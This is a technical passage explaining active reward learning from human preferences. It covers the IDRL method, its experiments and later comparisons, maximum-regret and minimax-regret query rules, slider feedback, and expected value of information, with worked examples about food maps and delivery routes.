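Separating the steps creates another risk, because step 1 picks a pair without checking whether any available question is relevant to it. If the robot could ask only about the cherry and the pear, every query would score 0 and Var(D) would stay at 2. With the same candidates, step 1 would then pick the same pair again, and the robot could use up its questions without learning anything relevant. The bandit analyses exclude this case by assumption. Fiez and colleagues assume that the measurements span the whole space of unknowns, and Kirschner and colleagues require, at a minimum, that the available signals be enough to estimate every difference between actions. A designer who uses IDRL has to make sure that the query pool is similarly informative.

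### The neural-network version

Gaussian processes work well when the designer can specify in advance which states should have similar rewards. For harder simulated-robot tasks, Lindner and colleagues use a neural network that learns its own features from comparisons of short clips of behavior. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units. The second outputs a feature vector, φ, for each observation and action, and the predicted reward is the weighted sum ⟨w, φ⟩. The learner trains the features and the weights w together under the Bradley-Terry model, with a penalty on large weights that acts as a normal prior.

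The learner freezes the features after training and treats only the 64 weights in w as uncertain, whereas a full posterior over the network would cover more than 4,000 weights. The idea comes from *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which places a Bayesian linear regression on the last hidden layer and keeps a single estimate of every other weight. The drawback is that the posterior leaves out uncertainty about the features. If the network gives two situations the same features, their rewards are equal for every possible w, so no query will appear useful for telling them apart.

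Even with fixed features, Bradley-Terry answers don't produce a normal posterior for w. The learner therefore uses a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable w and fits a normal distribution around it. Its covariance is M⁻¹, where M is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the negative log posterior at that point. A sharply curved peak has a large Hessian and so a small variance. Lindner and colleagues omit the minus sign from their definition of M, but without it M⁻¹ can't be a covariance matrix. They describe the Laplace approximation as very basic and use it because it lets them keep the Gaussian formulas.

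For this model the Hessian is

M = 2λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

Here λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the comparisons so far. For each comparison, x is the difference between the total features of the two clips, and p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip.

The two steps then work as before, except that v is now the difference between the expected discounted features that two policies collect. Step 1 picks the pair of policies with the largest vᵀM⁻¹v. For each possible comparison, step 2 adds that comparison's term to M to get a new matrix M_q, then scores the comparison at −vᵀM_q⁻¹v, so the highest score means the smallest remaining variance.

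The score again doesn't depend on the person's answer, because the curvature at a given w is the same whichever clip the person prefers. A real answer would also move the most probable w, and the curvature at the new point would be different. The scores leave out this change, and the learner corrects for it only when it retrains the network and recalculates M.

Unlike in the Gaussian version, the predicted answer affects the score here. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely under the model, but about 0.05 when one of them has a 95% chance. A comparison with a predictable answer therefore scores low, even if it concerns exactly the features on which the two policies differ. Comparing a clip with itself gives x = 0 and removes no variance, so this version avoids the useless question that volume removal can favor.

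To save time, the learner doesn't recalculate the scores after every answer. It ranks the possible comparisons, gives the person the top few together, and then retrains. Most of the questions come early in training. Because the learner scores each comparison separately, it can choose two that are nearly identical, even though the second would add much less information once the person had answered the first.

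## What the experiments with information-directed reward learning found

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on tasks ranging from a chain of 20 states to simulated robots with neural-network reward models. In every test, a program answered the queries in place of a person. Where the experimenters did not know the optimal policy, they measured regret against a policy trained on the true reward.

The experiments mainly compare information-directed reward learning with uniform sampling, which picks queries at random from the pool, and with reward information gain. When answers are numbers, they also include expected improvement, which looks for the state or clip with the highest rating. In the Gaussian-process tests, all learners on a given task share a reward model, a query pool and a planner, so any consistent difference in regret comes from the choice of queries.

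### Small environments

The simplest test, called Chain, has 20 states in a row. Both of the agent's actions move it right in the first ten states, while in the last ten it can choose between left and right. The agent starts in a random state. Its policy doesn't affect how often it visits each of the first ten states, except those near the boundary between the two halves, so the unaffected states have entries of 0 in the difference vector v.

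Questions about those states can still help a little, because the Gaussian process models the rewards of nearby states as correlated. With the settings used here, the correlation is 0.61 for states three steps apart and about 0.004 for states ten steps apart. A rating of state 9 therefore provides information about state 12, but a rating of state 1 provides almost no information about the states where the agent has a choice.

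The gridworlds are larger versions of the food map. Each is a 10 × 10 grid with randomly placed walls and 20 objects, two each of ten types. Each type has a random reward between −1 and 1, and empty cells are worth 0. The agent has to find the most valuable object, and it can ask for a rating of one cell or a comparison of two.

Over 30 random seeds, IDRL found better policies with fewer queries in both environments, whether it asked for ratings or comparisons. As on the food map, it did so even though its mean squared error over all states was usually higher than the baselines'.

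The lead over uniform sampling is unsurprising in the gridworlds, where 80 of the 100 cells are empty. Four out of five random ratings are of an empty cell, and about 64% of random comparisons pair two empty cells. Reward information gain is a stronger baseline because the reward model encodes which objects are of the same type, so further ratings of empty cells add little information. But it doesn't account for which objects the agent can reach.

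### Driving

The Driver task uses the simulated three-lane road that Sadigh and colleagues introduced. In each run, the experimenters drew a true reward function at random, with weights on lane position, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. They also drew 200 reward functions from the learner's prior, optimized a policy for each, and let the learner ask how any two policies compared, which gives 19,900 possible questions.

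IDRL again had the lowest regret, but its lead over reward information gain was small. Lindner and colleagues attributed this to the simple environment. Only four weights matter, so learning the whole reward takes few questions. The query pool probably narrowed the gap too. Every option in it is the best policy for some reward function that was possible under the learner's prior, so even a rule that ignores behavior can only select questions about sensible driving. The test also included the maximum-regret rule, but Lindner and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance, so their result is weak evidence against it.

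### The corridor tasks

Standard simulated-robot tasks were too easy for a Gaussian process because their reward is proportional to forward speed, so Lindner and colleagues built a harder one. A robot starts at the left end of a corridor of 13 cells and has to stop at a goal cell. Its reward is proportional to its velocity toward the goal, so moving right earns positive reward before the goal and negative reward after it. The learner models this reward with 39 weights, three for each cell, and requests numerical ratings of short clips from a fixed exploration policy that moves the robot around the whole corridor.

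The task used two robots, a Swimmer and an Ant. The table gives the regret after 20 queries. The ± figures are presumably standard errors, as in the accompanying plots.

| Acquisition rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Reward information gain | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |

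IDRL's regret was about 80% lower than uniform sampling's with the Swimmer and 85% lower with the Ant. Reward information gain did no better than random questions, and with the Ant it may have done worse.

Twenty ratings cannot determine 39 weights, so the learner has to leave part of the reward unknown. The baselines spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting position, then moved its questions along the corridor as the reward model improved and the learned policy began to move. Replacing the candidate policies after each answer helped, but IDRL still beat every baseline when its candidates stayed fixed from the start. Its estimate of the weights was not necessarily more accurate overall than the baselines' estimates, measured by cosine similarity.

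These are the largest gains in the original experiments, and the method's inventors designed the task. The corridor has many unknowns, allows few questions, and has a reward that matters only where the robot is about to go. Those conditions may be common in practice, but the driving result shows that much of the advantage can disappear without them.

### Eight tasks with neural networks

Lindner and colleagues tested the neural-network version on eight standard control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, most of which involve making a simulated body walk, hop or swim. They ran each task with five random seeds, and each run used 1,400 comparisons of 40-step clips. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

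On average over the eight tasks, IDRL reached good policies faster than uniform sampling and reward information gain, but the results varied by task. IDRL was clearly better on Hopper, about level on Walker2d, and worse than uniform sampling on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah.

An average like this can hide losses on most tasks, since a 40-point lead on one task would outweigh a 5-point loss on each of the other seven. The results for single tasks are also uncertain because they depend on five runs per method. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the mean, compared with about 2.0 for 30 runs. The plot of average scores shows only one standard error.

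It is also harder here to credit the acquisition rule, because IDRL had a larger pool of possible questions than the baselines, drawn from its candidate policies as well as the main policy. Lindner and colleagues tested a version restricted to the smaller pool, which usually did worse but did better on Swimmer. They suspect that much of the variation comes from which questions are available.

The reward-information-gain baseline may also have been weaker than a rule that actually maximizes information gain. Lindner and colleagues' published code calls the three rules for these tasks "random", "variance" and "idrl", so the baseline apparently picks the comparison with the largest variance. That matches information gain when all answers are equally noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, some answers are noisier than others, so a pure variance rule could favor a comparison whose answer the learner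 can already predict.

The schedule of questions limits how much any rule for choosing them could help. The experiments collect 350 comparisons, a quarter of the total, before policy training starts, and in the pseudocode IDRL's scores aren't used to choose them. The other 1,050 are split into 1,000 batches whose sizes shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the first batch would hold about 140 comparisons, all chosen from one round of scores. IDRL scores each comparison separately, so many of the 140 could be near-duplicates. Nobody has tested whether this explains the poor results on some tasks.

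Lindner and colleagues explicitly tuned two settings, both on HalfCheetah alone. They chose the number of batches from four values using random queries, then chose how often IDRL updates its candidates from seven values. IDRL did worse than uniform sampling on HalfCheetah, so overfitting to the tuning task cannot explain its gains on the other tasks. But the batch schedule was chosen for random queries, and it may not suit a method that ranks its queries. Other settings could change the per-task results in either direction.

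### What simulated answers leave untested

The simulated answers also made the learner's task easier, and running 30 seeds does not correct for this. In Chain, the true reward is drawn from the same Gaussian process that the learner uses as its prior. In Driver, the true weights are drawn from a matching normal distribution, and the answers follow the linear model that the learner assumes. These tests therefore measure how well IDRL chooses questions when its prior over rewards and its model of the person's answers are roughly right. With a badly chosen prior, the learner could assign high probability to a state being irrelevant and never query it.

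People may also find IDRL's questions hard. The questions concern the difference between two policies that both look promising, and the Gaussian-process version doesn't account for close comparisons being harder to judge. In the corridor tasks, the program rates a clip by the robot's velocity toward the goal. A person watching could say whether the robot was making progress but would struggle to put a consistent number on it. The IDRL experiments included no user studies like those Bıyık and colleagues ran for reward information gain.

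### Comparisons by other groups

*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* raises a practical objection to IDRL.

The 2022 paper notes that IDRL trains several policies to choose its queries, which does not scale to tasks where training an agent takes a lot of computation. Two later comparisons avoid some of this computation by working offline, where the learner trains on a fixed set of recorded behavior and cannot try out new actions.

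The more informative of the two experiments is in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*. Its learners all use the same reward model and planner, and differ only in the rule for choosing which recorded steps to label. IDRL normally runs its candidate policies to find out what they do, but here the experimenters estimated this from the recorded data. They averaged over 50 trials and counted the labels each rule needed to reach a given fraction of the return available with every step labeled.

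One baseline labels the step with the most uncertain reward. When ratings are equally noisy, this ranks steps the same way as reward information gain, so the experiment repeats the central comparison of the original work. The table gives the percentage of states each rule had to label. SURE, the paper's own rule, combines uncertainty with an estimate of whether a state leads to valuable states.

| Task and target | Uniform | Reward uncertainty | IDRL | SURE |
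|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 80% | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Medium maze, 95% | 2.25 | 1.96 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Large maze, 80% | 2.38 | 2.12 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Large maze, 95% | 2.88 | 2.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| HalfCheetah, 80% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah, 90% | 2.65 | 0.59 | 2.22 | 0.45 |
| HalfCheetah, 95% | 7.06 | 2.49 | 6.18 | 0.71 |

To reach these targets in the mazes, IDRL needed 16% to 23% as many labels as reward uncertainty. On HalfCheetah, however, it needed 2.5 times as many labels as reward uncertainty to reach the 95% level and about seven times as many to reach 80%. It also did far worse than random labeling at the 80% level. IDRL reached 80% and 90% after nearly the same number of labels, so it seems to have learned little of use before then.

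The paper's explanation is that IDRL needs reliable estimates of return, which are harder to get from HalfCheetah's higher-dimensional data. That is plausible, but IDRL also did worse than uniform sampling on HalfCheetah in the original tests, where it could run its policies. HalfCheetah's reward may be part of the reason. It depends mainly on forward speed everywhere, so almost any label is useful to the learner, and choosing labels selectively adds little. In a maze, by contrast, only the goal gives a reward, so most labels are irrelevant to the route.

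Bajgar and colleagues also found that results depended on the task, using a different learner that asks an expert to annotate single states. On an 8 × 8 gridworld where the agent could start anywhere, seeking information about the reward worked about as well as seeking information about regret. On another task, seeking information about the reward remained competitive for learning the reward but did worse on regret.

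In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the official IDRL code on offline tasks with only ten comparisons and five seeds. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, IDRL averaged 57.0, compared with 65.3 for the new method, OPRIDE, and 30.4 for OPRL, which selects clips for comparison when several reward models disagree on them. The order was the same on a fuller set of 24 tasks, where IDRL scored higher than OPRL on 20. On six maze tasks with a four-legged robot, IDRL averaged 52.8, OPRL 27.1 and OPRIDE 56.8.

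These scores are encouraging for so few questions, but they come from comparing whole systems. The methods differ in their reward models as well as in how they choose questions, and the comparison doesn't include a version of IDRL that asks random questions. In the mazes, IDRL scored only 2.4 points higher than Preference Transformer, a reward-learning method with a different reward model, which scored 50.4.

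Yang and colleagues also report the only results for IDRL with human answers. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. IDRL scored higher than OPRL on all five, for example 15.3 against 9.6 on Pong, and lower than OPRIDE on all five. However, OPRIDE's rule selected the questions. If every method trained on those same answers, the scores compare the methods' reward models and training rather than how they choose questions, and IDRL has never been tested with people answering the questions it selects.

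## Maximum-regret questions in robot preference learning

In step 1 of IDRL, the learner looks for two policies whose difference in return is uncertain. A learner can instead look for the worst mistake it could still make and ask a question that would reveal it. Roboticists have designed comparison questions around this idea. An older version uses yes-or-no questions about single rewards.

### Minimax regret

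Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, work without probabilities. (They first presented the paper in 2009.) Their learner knows only that the true reward function lies in some feasible set, for example because each reward has a lower and an upper bound. With f and g as the visitation vectors of two policies, three formulas define minimax regret:

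R(f, r) = max over g of ⟨g, r⟩ − ⟨f, r⟩

MR(f) = max over feasible r of R(f, r)

MMR = min over f of MR(f)

R is the regret of a policy under one reward function, and MR is the policy's largest regret under any feasible reward function. The learner chooses the policy with the smallest MR. If that MR is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whatever the true reward is.

On the food map, suppose the apple is worth between 0 and 4 points and the corn between 1 and 2. Compared with the corn route, the apple route can lose at most 2 points, if the apple is worth 0 and the corn 2. The corn route can lose up to 3 compared with the apple route, if the apple is worth 4 and the corn 1. A robot that has to commit to one route therefore takes the apple route, which has the smaller maximum regret. Under maximin, a more common criterion that picks the policy with the best worst-case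 return, the robot would go to the corn, which is worth at least 1 point, while the apple might be worth nothing.

The robot asks questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the current bounds. For example, if it asks whether the apple is worth at least 2, either answer improves the worst case. If the person says yes, the apple route cannot lose. If the person says no, the robot switches to the corn route, which can now lose at most 1 point.

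To choose which reward to ask about, Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each reward's interval by how often the chosen policy, or the rival policy that makes it look worst, would collect that reward. This heuristic never selects the pear, because neither policy visits it. It can select the cherry, because it counts each policy's visits separately, whereas IDRL uses the difference between them.

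Even so, the heuristic saved many questions. In 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the learner found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. The reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length at the end. Always asking about the widest interval left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger task, allocating computing resources to two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 107 of the 900 state-action pairs on average.

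Regan and Boutilier assume that people never answer wrongly. They could calculate minimax regret exactly only for small problems, but a faster approximation kept the average error well under 10%.

### Scoring a pair of paths

Wilde and colleagues came to regret through research on robust shortest paths. Their maximum-regret rule uses comparisons and allows for wrong answers. The robot knows which features matter to the person but not their weights, and it proceeds as follows:

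1. Sample a set of weight vectors at random.
2. For each weight vector, use the planner to find the best path.
3. For every pair of weight vectors, calculate how badly each one's path does under the other's weights.
4. Add the two results and multiply the sum by the posterior probabilities of both weight vectors.
5. Show the person the two paths from the top-scoring pair, update the probabilities, and return to step 3.

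The robot chooses questions by the worst case, but when its questions run out, it takes the path that is best for the average weights under its posterior. The method has no equivalent of Regan and Boutilier's bound on the loss.

Write c(P, w) for the cost of path P under weights w. If P is the best path for w_P and Q is the best path for w_Q, the regret of P under w_Q is a ratio:

ρ(P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c(Q, w_Q)

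A ratio of 1 means that P is as good as Q, and a ratio of 2 means that it costs twice as much. Adding the regret in the other direction gives the symmetric regret, and the full score is

p(w_P) p(w_Q) [ρ(P, w_Q) + ρ(Q, w_P)]

where p is the posterior probability given the answers so far. To update it, the robot assumes that the person picks the cheaper path with a fixed probability, which Wilde and colleagues set at 0.85. Before rescaling, an answer multiplies the probability of each weight vector by 0.85 if the vector agrees with it and by 0.15 if it doesn't.

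Suppose a delivery robot knows that each minute of travel lowers the person's reward by 1 point, but not whether a puddle lowers it by 0.5 points or 8. The robot can choose from three routes. The table also includes an intermediate possibility, 2.5 points, which becomes relevant later.

| Route | Minutes | Puddles | Cost if a puddle is 0.5 | Cost if a puddle is 2.5 | Cost if a puddle is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
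| Wet | 4 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Middle | 6 | 1 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 14 |
| Dry | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With weights (1, 0.5), the wet route is best, with a cost of 5 compared with 10 for the dry route. With weights (1, 8), the dry route is best, with a cost of 10 compared with 20 for the wet route. In both cases, the other route has twice the cost of the best one. If the two weight vectors are equally likely, the pair scores 0.5 × 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 1, and the robot asks the person to choose between the two routes.

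A third weight vector, (1, 2.5), makes the middle route best. If all three vectors are equally probable, wet against dry still has the highest score, at 0.44, followed by middle against dry at 0.29 and wet against middle at 0.26. If the person picks the wet route, the probability that a puddle subtracts 8 points drops from 33% to 8%. Wet against middle then scores highest, so the robot asks about that pair next.

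If the person then picks the middle route, the weights (1, 2.5) have a probability of 74%, and the formula, taken literally, scores a useless question above every real one. Any path has a ratio of 1 to itself, so comparing the middle route with itself scores 0.74² × 2 = 1.09, while the best real question scores 0.25. Volume removal has the same defect. Excluding identical paths or subtracting 1 from each ratio can fix the formula.

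### Ratios and differences

The driving experiments used rewards instead of costs, so Wilde and colleagues changed the regret to 1 − R(P, w_Q)/R(Q, w_Q), where R(P, w) is the return of path P under weights w. This version gives identical paths a regret of zero, but it fails when returns can be negative. If the best path has a return of −2 and a much worse one has a return of −6, the regret is 1 − (−6)/(−2) = −2, which is lower than the regret for choosing the best path. If the best return is just above zero, a modest loss can also produce a very large regret.

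Lindner and colleagues had negative returns in their experiments. On the advice of the rule's inventors, they switched to the plain difference R(Q, w_Q) − R(P, w_Q), which is regret as defined in earlier sections. Adding the two directions gives

(w_P − w_Q) · (Φ(P) − Φ(Q))

where Φ is the vector of a path's features. This is zero whenever two weight vectors share a best path, however far apart the vectors are, so the robot doesn't spend questions telling them apart.

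Doubling a weight vector doubles the difference, even though the best path and the ratio stay the same, so a designer who uses the difference has to keep the weight vectors at comparable lengths. The ratio, however, is affected by adding a constant to the scores. If every path gains 100 points, every ratio looks close to perfect, while the difference doesn't change.

### Ten questions to a simulated person

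Wilde and colleagues compared their rule with reward information gain on three simulated tasks, using 10 questions and 200 repetitions. The robot assumed that the simulated person was 85% reliable on every question, but the person made more mistakes when the two paths were similar.

On Driver, which has four features, reward information gain learned the weights more accurately than maximum regret, but the two methods' path errors were about equal. Maximum regret led between the second and eighth questions, and information gain was slightly ahead in the last two.

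Extended Driver adds features such as acceleration and distance traveled. There, information gain made little progress after the sixth question and finished with a median path error of about 0.05 and an upper quartile of 0.2. Under maximum regret, the mean and median errors were close to zero by the eighth question, although neither rule learned the weights well.

The third task, Mobile, has 19 weights: one for travel time and one for each of 18 areas that a person might want a robot to use or avoid. With maximum regret, nearly every run found the best path within five questions. With information gain, the median error reached zero at the eighth question, but the mean error was still about 0.15. Errors in the estimated weights were equally large under both rules.

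These results favor maximum regret when there are many weights, but Mobile is easier than its 19 weights suggest because the robot chose from only 5 to 32 precomputed paths, depending on the start and goal. Both rules used the same paths, so maximum regret's lead there didn't come from better options. In the driving tasks, information gain used a pool of random paths, but Wilde and colleagues report that giving it optimal paths made no difference. However, the two methods used different models of the person's mistakes, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the models from those of the questions.

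Maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer. On Driver, the simulated person had a mean probability of 0.94 of picking the truly better path, compared with 0.84 under information gain. The figures were 0.96 and 0.92 on Extended Driver, and 0.99 for both rules on Mobile. This is surprising because only information gain has a term that favors easy questions. Wilde and colleagues attribute it to the large difference in cost between the two paths.

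That difference is large for people whose weights match one of the two sampled vectors, but it can be zero for someone whose weights fall in between. For a person who counts a puddle as 3 penalty points, the wet and dry routes both total 10, so they would answer the robot's first question at random. They prefer the middle route, which totals 9.

On Driver, path error predicts behavior in new scenes far better than weight error does. The same test on Extended Driver, with 40 simulated people and 200 estimates of each person's weights, gave correlations of 0.80 for path error and 0.27 for weight error. This supports judging a learner by its paths, at least when features describe general driving style. It is not evidence for the maximum-regret rule, because the estimates did not depend on how the robot chose its questions.

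### Answers on a slider

A choice between two paths reveals which one a person prefers but not by how much. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced it with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for Q, to 1, a strong preference for P. A person who makes no errors sets the slider at

ψ = (R(P) − R(Q)) / (αδ)

or at the nearer end if this falls outside the range. Here δ is the largest difference in return between any two paths, and α is the fraction of δ at which the slider reaches its end. If δ is 10 and α is 0.5, a lead of 2 points puts the slider at 0.4, and a lead of 5 points or more puts it at 1.

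Without noise, a choice rules out all the weight vectors on one side of a plane. For a given α, a slider setting between the two ends leaves only a thin surface of possible weight vectors. Real answers are noisy, so the robot treats the setting as ψ plus normal noise, rounded to the nearest mark. The robot also doesn't know α, so it estimates α together with the weights.

The maximum-regret score carries over almost unchanged. It uses differences, and each posterior probability now covers α as well as the weights. Information gain needs more calculation because the robot has to consider every slider setting for every pair of paths, and there are 21 settings when the marks are 0.1 apart.

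Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues ran 284 simulations of a ten-feature driving task, with 20 questions in each. The table gives average results from their appendix, where the final figures differ slightly from those in the main text. "Choice" means the person could answer P, Q or "about equal". Alignment is the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, and relative reward is the return of the learned path as a share of the best possible return.

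| Answers and rule | Alignment after 20 | Relative reward after 5 | Relative reward after 10 | Relative reward after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider, information gain | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Slider, maximum regret | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Slider, random | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Choice, information gain | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Choice, maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
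| Choice, random | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

With the slider, maximum regret was no better than random questions at learning the weights, but it produced the best paths after five questions. Its lead over information gain had almost disappeared by the tenth question, and with choices instead of the slider, it had fallen behind by the twentieth. This result is less favorable than the 2020 result on Extended Driver. Asking only about the best path seems to help mainly in the first few questions, at least on this task.

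In a third test, maximum-regret questions were worse than random ones for predicting the person's answers to new, randomly chosen comparisons when noise was low. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues point out that many of these comparisons involve poor paths, which the robot had no reason to ask about. This weakness matters if the robot has to rank bad options, but it doesn't affect the path the robot takes.

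In two studies, with 18 and 14 people, a robot arm learned how to serve a drink. Ten slider answers predicted people's later slider settings better than ten choices did. However, people did not rate the resulting behavior significantly higher, and they found choices easier to give. Both studies used only random or information-gain questions, so they do not show how people cope with maximum-regret questions. People's answers were also noisier than the simulated ones. The noise level that best fitted a pilot study was 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the main simulations.

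### The failed reproduction

Lindner and colleagues implemented maximum regret for the Driver task and got weaker results than Wilde and colleagues had. They believe their reward model, environment or scoring formula probably differed from the original, but they could not find out which difference mattered because Wilde and colleagues had not released their code. Most of their tests used a Gaussian-process reward model, but they got similar results with the original model, which has a fixed chance of a wrong answer.

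Using differences instead of ratios probably isn't the whole explanation, since the slider experiments also used differences and found good paths. The length of the weight vectors may have contributed. Lindner and colleagues drew theirs from a normal distribution, which produces both long and short vectors, and long ones inflate the difference. Nobody has tested this, but Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues published code for their slider experiments, which should make a new comparison easier.

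### Where the worst case misleads

The posterior probabilities in the score are meant to keep the robot from asking about unlikely mistakes, but they do this imperfectly because each probability belongs to a single weight vector, and the score doesn't add up the vectors that share a best path. Suppose the robot has sampled 200 equally likely weight vectors, of which 99 lead to path A, 100 to path B and one to path C. Choosing wrongly between A and B loses 1 point, and between A and C, 3 points. Comparing A with C then scores three times as high as comparing A with B, although C has only a 0.5% chance of being the best path.

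The score also does not measure how much the robot would learn from the answer. Maximum regret performs the equivalent of IDRL's step 1, then uses the chosen pair as the question. Skipping step 2 saves computation. But if the two paths differ in ten features, a single choice reveals little about which feature mattered, and the robot cannot ask a more specific question instead.

Both options in a question must be the best path for some weight vector, so the robot cannot use this rule to ask for ratings of single states or comparisons of short clips. Lindner and colleagues left the rule out of their corridor and neural-network experiments for this reason. The robot must also run a planner for every weight vector it samples.

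The same restriction helps the person answering, who sees only paths that would be right for someone. Questions chosen by information gain tend to compare paths that the robot's current estimate rates equally. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), this is a problem near the end of learning, when the estimate is almost right but the paths shown are nearly unrelated to what the person wants. The person may then see little sign that the robot is improving.

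### Later uses

Most later work has used parts of the maximum-regret method rather than testing the whole rule again. Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) presents maximum regret and information gain as two ways to choose slider questions. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) uses regret to choose which weight vectors a robot should plan for, and reports lower regret than uniform sampling with the same number of samples.

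*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also shows people paths that are each best for some weights, but it doesn't use regret to choose between them. The robot samples weight vectors from its current beliefs, plans a path for each, and selects the pair of paths with the most information gain. It also changes the simulated environment to make the options more revealing. In a study, 25 people gave these questions a median rating of 6 out of 7 for ease of comparison, against 4.5 and 5 for two other methods. Showing optimal paths may be enough to make questions easy, without a regret score, although the changes to the environment could also have helped. Tung and colleagues mention maximum regret as an alternative but did not test it, so their results don't show which score works better on the same set of paths.

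A study with 101 people shows that the choice between weight accuracy and regret also matters when people do the teaching. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) let each person choose which pairs to show the robot, while the robot reported what it had already learned. Reports that corrected the person's likely misconceptions led to better final alignment than reports that summarized the robot's average belief, but they had no advantage in how much regret people removed in their own rounds of teaching.

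## Expected improvement and expected policy change

Wilde and colleagues' rule scores a question by the worst mistake that the answer might expose. A learner can instead average over its beliefs and calculate how much better it expects to do once it has the answer. Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of information:

V(q) = E[ max over π of E(G(π) | y) ] − max over π of E(G(π))

Here y is the answer to query q. The first term is the expected return of the policy the learner would choose after receiving the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second term is the expected return of the best policy now.

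V(q) has the same units as the return, so a designer can weigh it against the burden of answering. *Active Collaborative Filtering* proposes this comparison for recommender systems, which would request another rating only when the expected benefit outweighs the delay, bandwidth or mental effort.

A question's value is never negative under the learner's own model, because the learner could always ignore the answer and keep its current policy. Averaged over the possible answers, that policy's expected return is the same as before. If the current policy would remain the best whatever the person said, the two terms are equal and the question has zero value. On the food map, no rating of the cherry would change the best policy, so asking for one has zero value, however uncertain the cherry's reward is.

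With two policies and normal beliefs, the value has a simple formula. Let m be the expected difference in return between them. The answer will move that expectation by an amount with standard deviation s, where s² is the reduction in Var(D). Then

V = s φ(m/s) − |m| Φ(−|m|/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. With the variances used earlier for the food map and two routes that look equally good, the comparison of apple and corn is worth 0.53 points and a rating of either food is worth 0.36. This is the same order in which IDRL ranks them. For any fixed pair of policies, V rises with s, so IDRL's second step and the value of information always agree about the best question. They can disagree about which pair of policies to investigate.

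### Questions that pay off only together

V(q) looks only one question ahead, so it can make useful questions seem worthless. Suppose a robot can collect either a cherry worth exactly 7 points or both the apple and the corn. The apple and the corn are each worth 0 or 4 points, independently and with equal probability. Collecting both has an expected return of 4, so the robot plans to take the cherry.

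If the person says the apple is worth 4, the second route's expected return rises to 6, which is still less than 7. The same is true of the corn, so each question alone has a value of zero. But there is a 25% chance that both foods are worth 4, and then the second route beats the cherry by 1 point, so the two questions together are worth 0.25 points. A learner that stops when no single question has positive value would ask neither.

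Information gain handles this case better. The difference in return between the routes has 1.5 bits of entropy, and a reliable answer about either food removes 0.5 bits, so IDRL would select such a question even though the first answer cannot change the decision. Looking further ahead would also solve the problem, but the computation grows quickly. With 100 possible questions and two answers to each, three steps of look-ahead cover 8 million sequences, each of which requires solving a planning problem.

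### The best options to recommend

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) write in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that directly optimizing even one step of look-ahead usually takes too much computation. They found a shortcut for questions in which a person picks a favorite from a set of options. Under very general assumptions, the best set to ask about is the same as the best set to recommend.

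A good recommendation set S has a high expected utility of selection,

EUS(S) = E[ max over x in S of u(x) ]

where u(x) is how much the person values option x. The set only has to contain something the person likes, whichever kind of person they turn out to be.

If people make no mistakes, the best recommendation set is also a best question. For any question of this kind, the system could instead offer a set containing the option it would choose after each possible answer. The person could then pick the option the system would have chosen for them, or another they liked more, so some recommendation set is at least as good as the question. Conversely, a system that asks about a recommendation set can give the person whatever they pick, or something better. The best achievable value is therefore the same for both tasks, and asking about the best recommendation set achieves it.

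The delivery robot from the previous section shows the difference between the two scores. Suppose the penalty for a puddle is equally likely to be 0.5, 2.5 or 8 points, and the person always answers correctly. Without asking, the robot would take the middle route, with an expected total penalty of 9.67 points.

| Pair of routes | Expected cost if the person takes their favorite of the two | Expected cost if the robot chooses any route after the answer |
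|---|---|---|
| Wet, dry | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Middle, dry | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| Wet, middle | 9.17 | 8.33 |

The first two pairs are equally good questions because both distinguish someone who strongly dislikes puddles from everyone else. But the second pair is a worse recommendation because it doesn't include the wet route, which the robot would take if the person answered "middle". Wet and dry is the best pair by both scores, with a value of information of 1.67 points.

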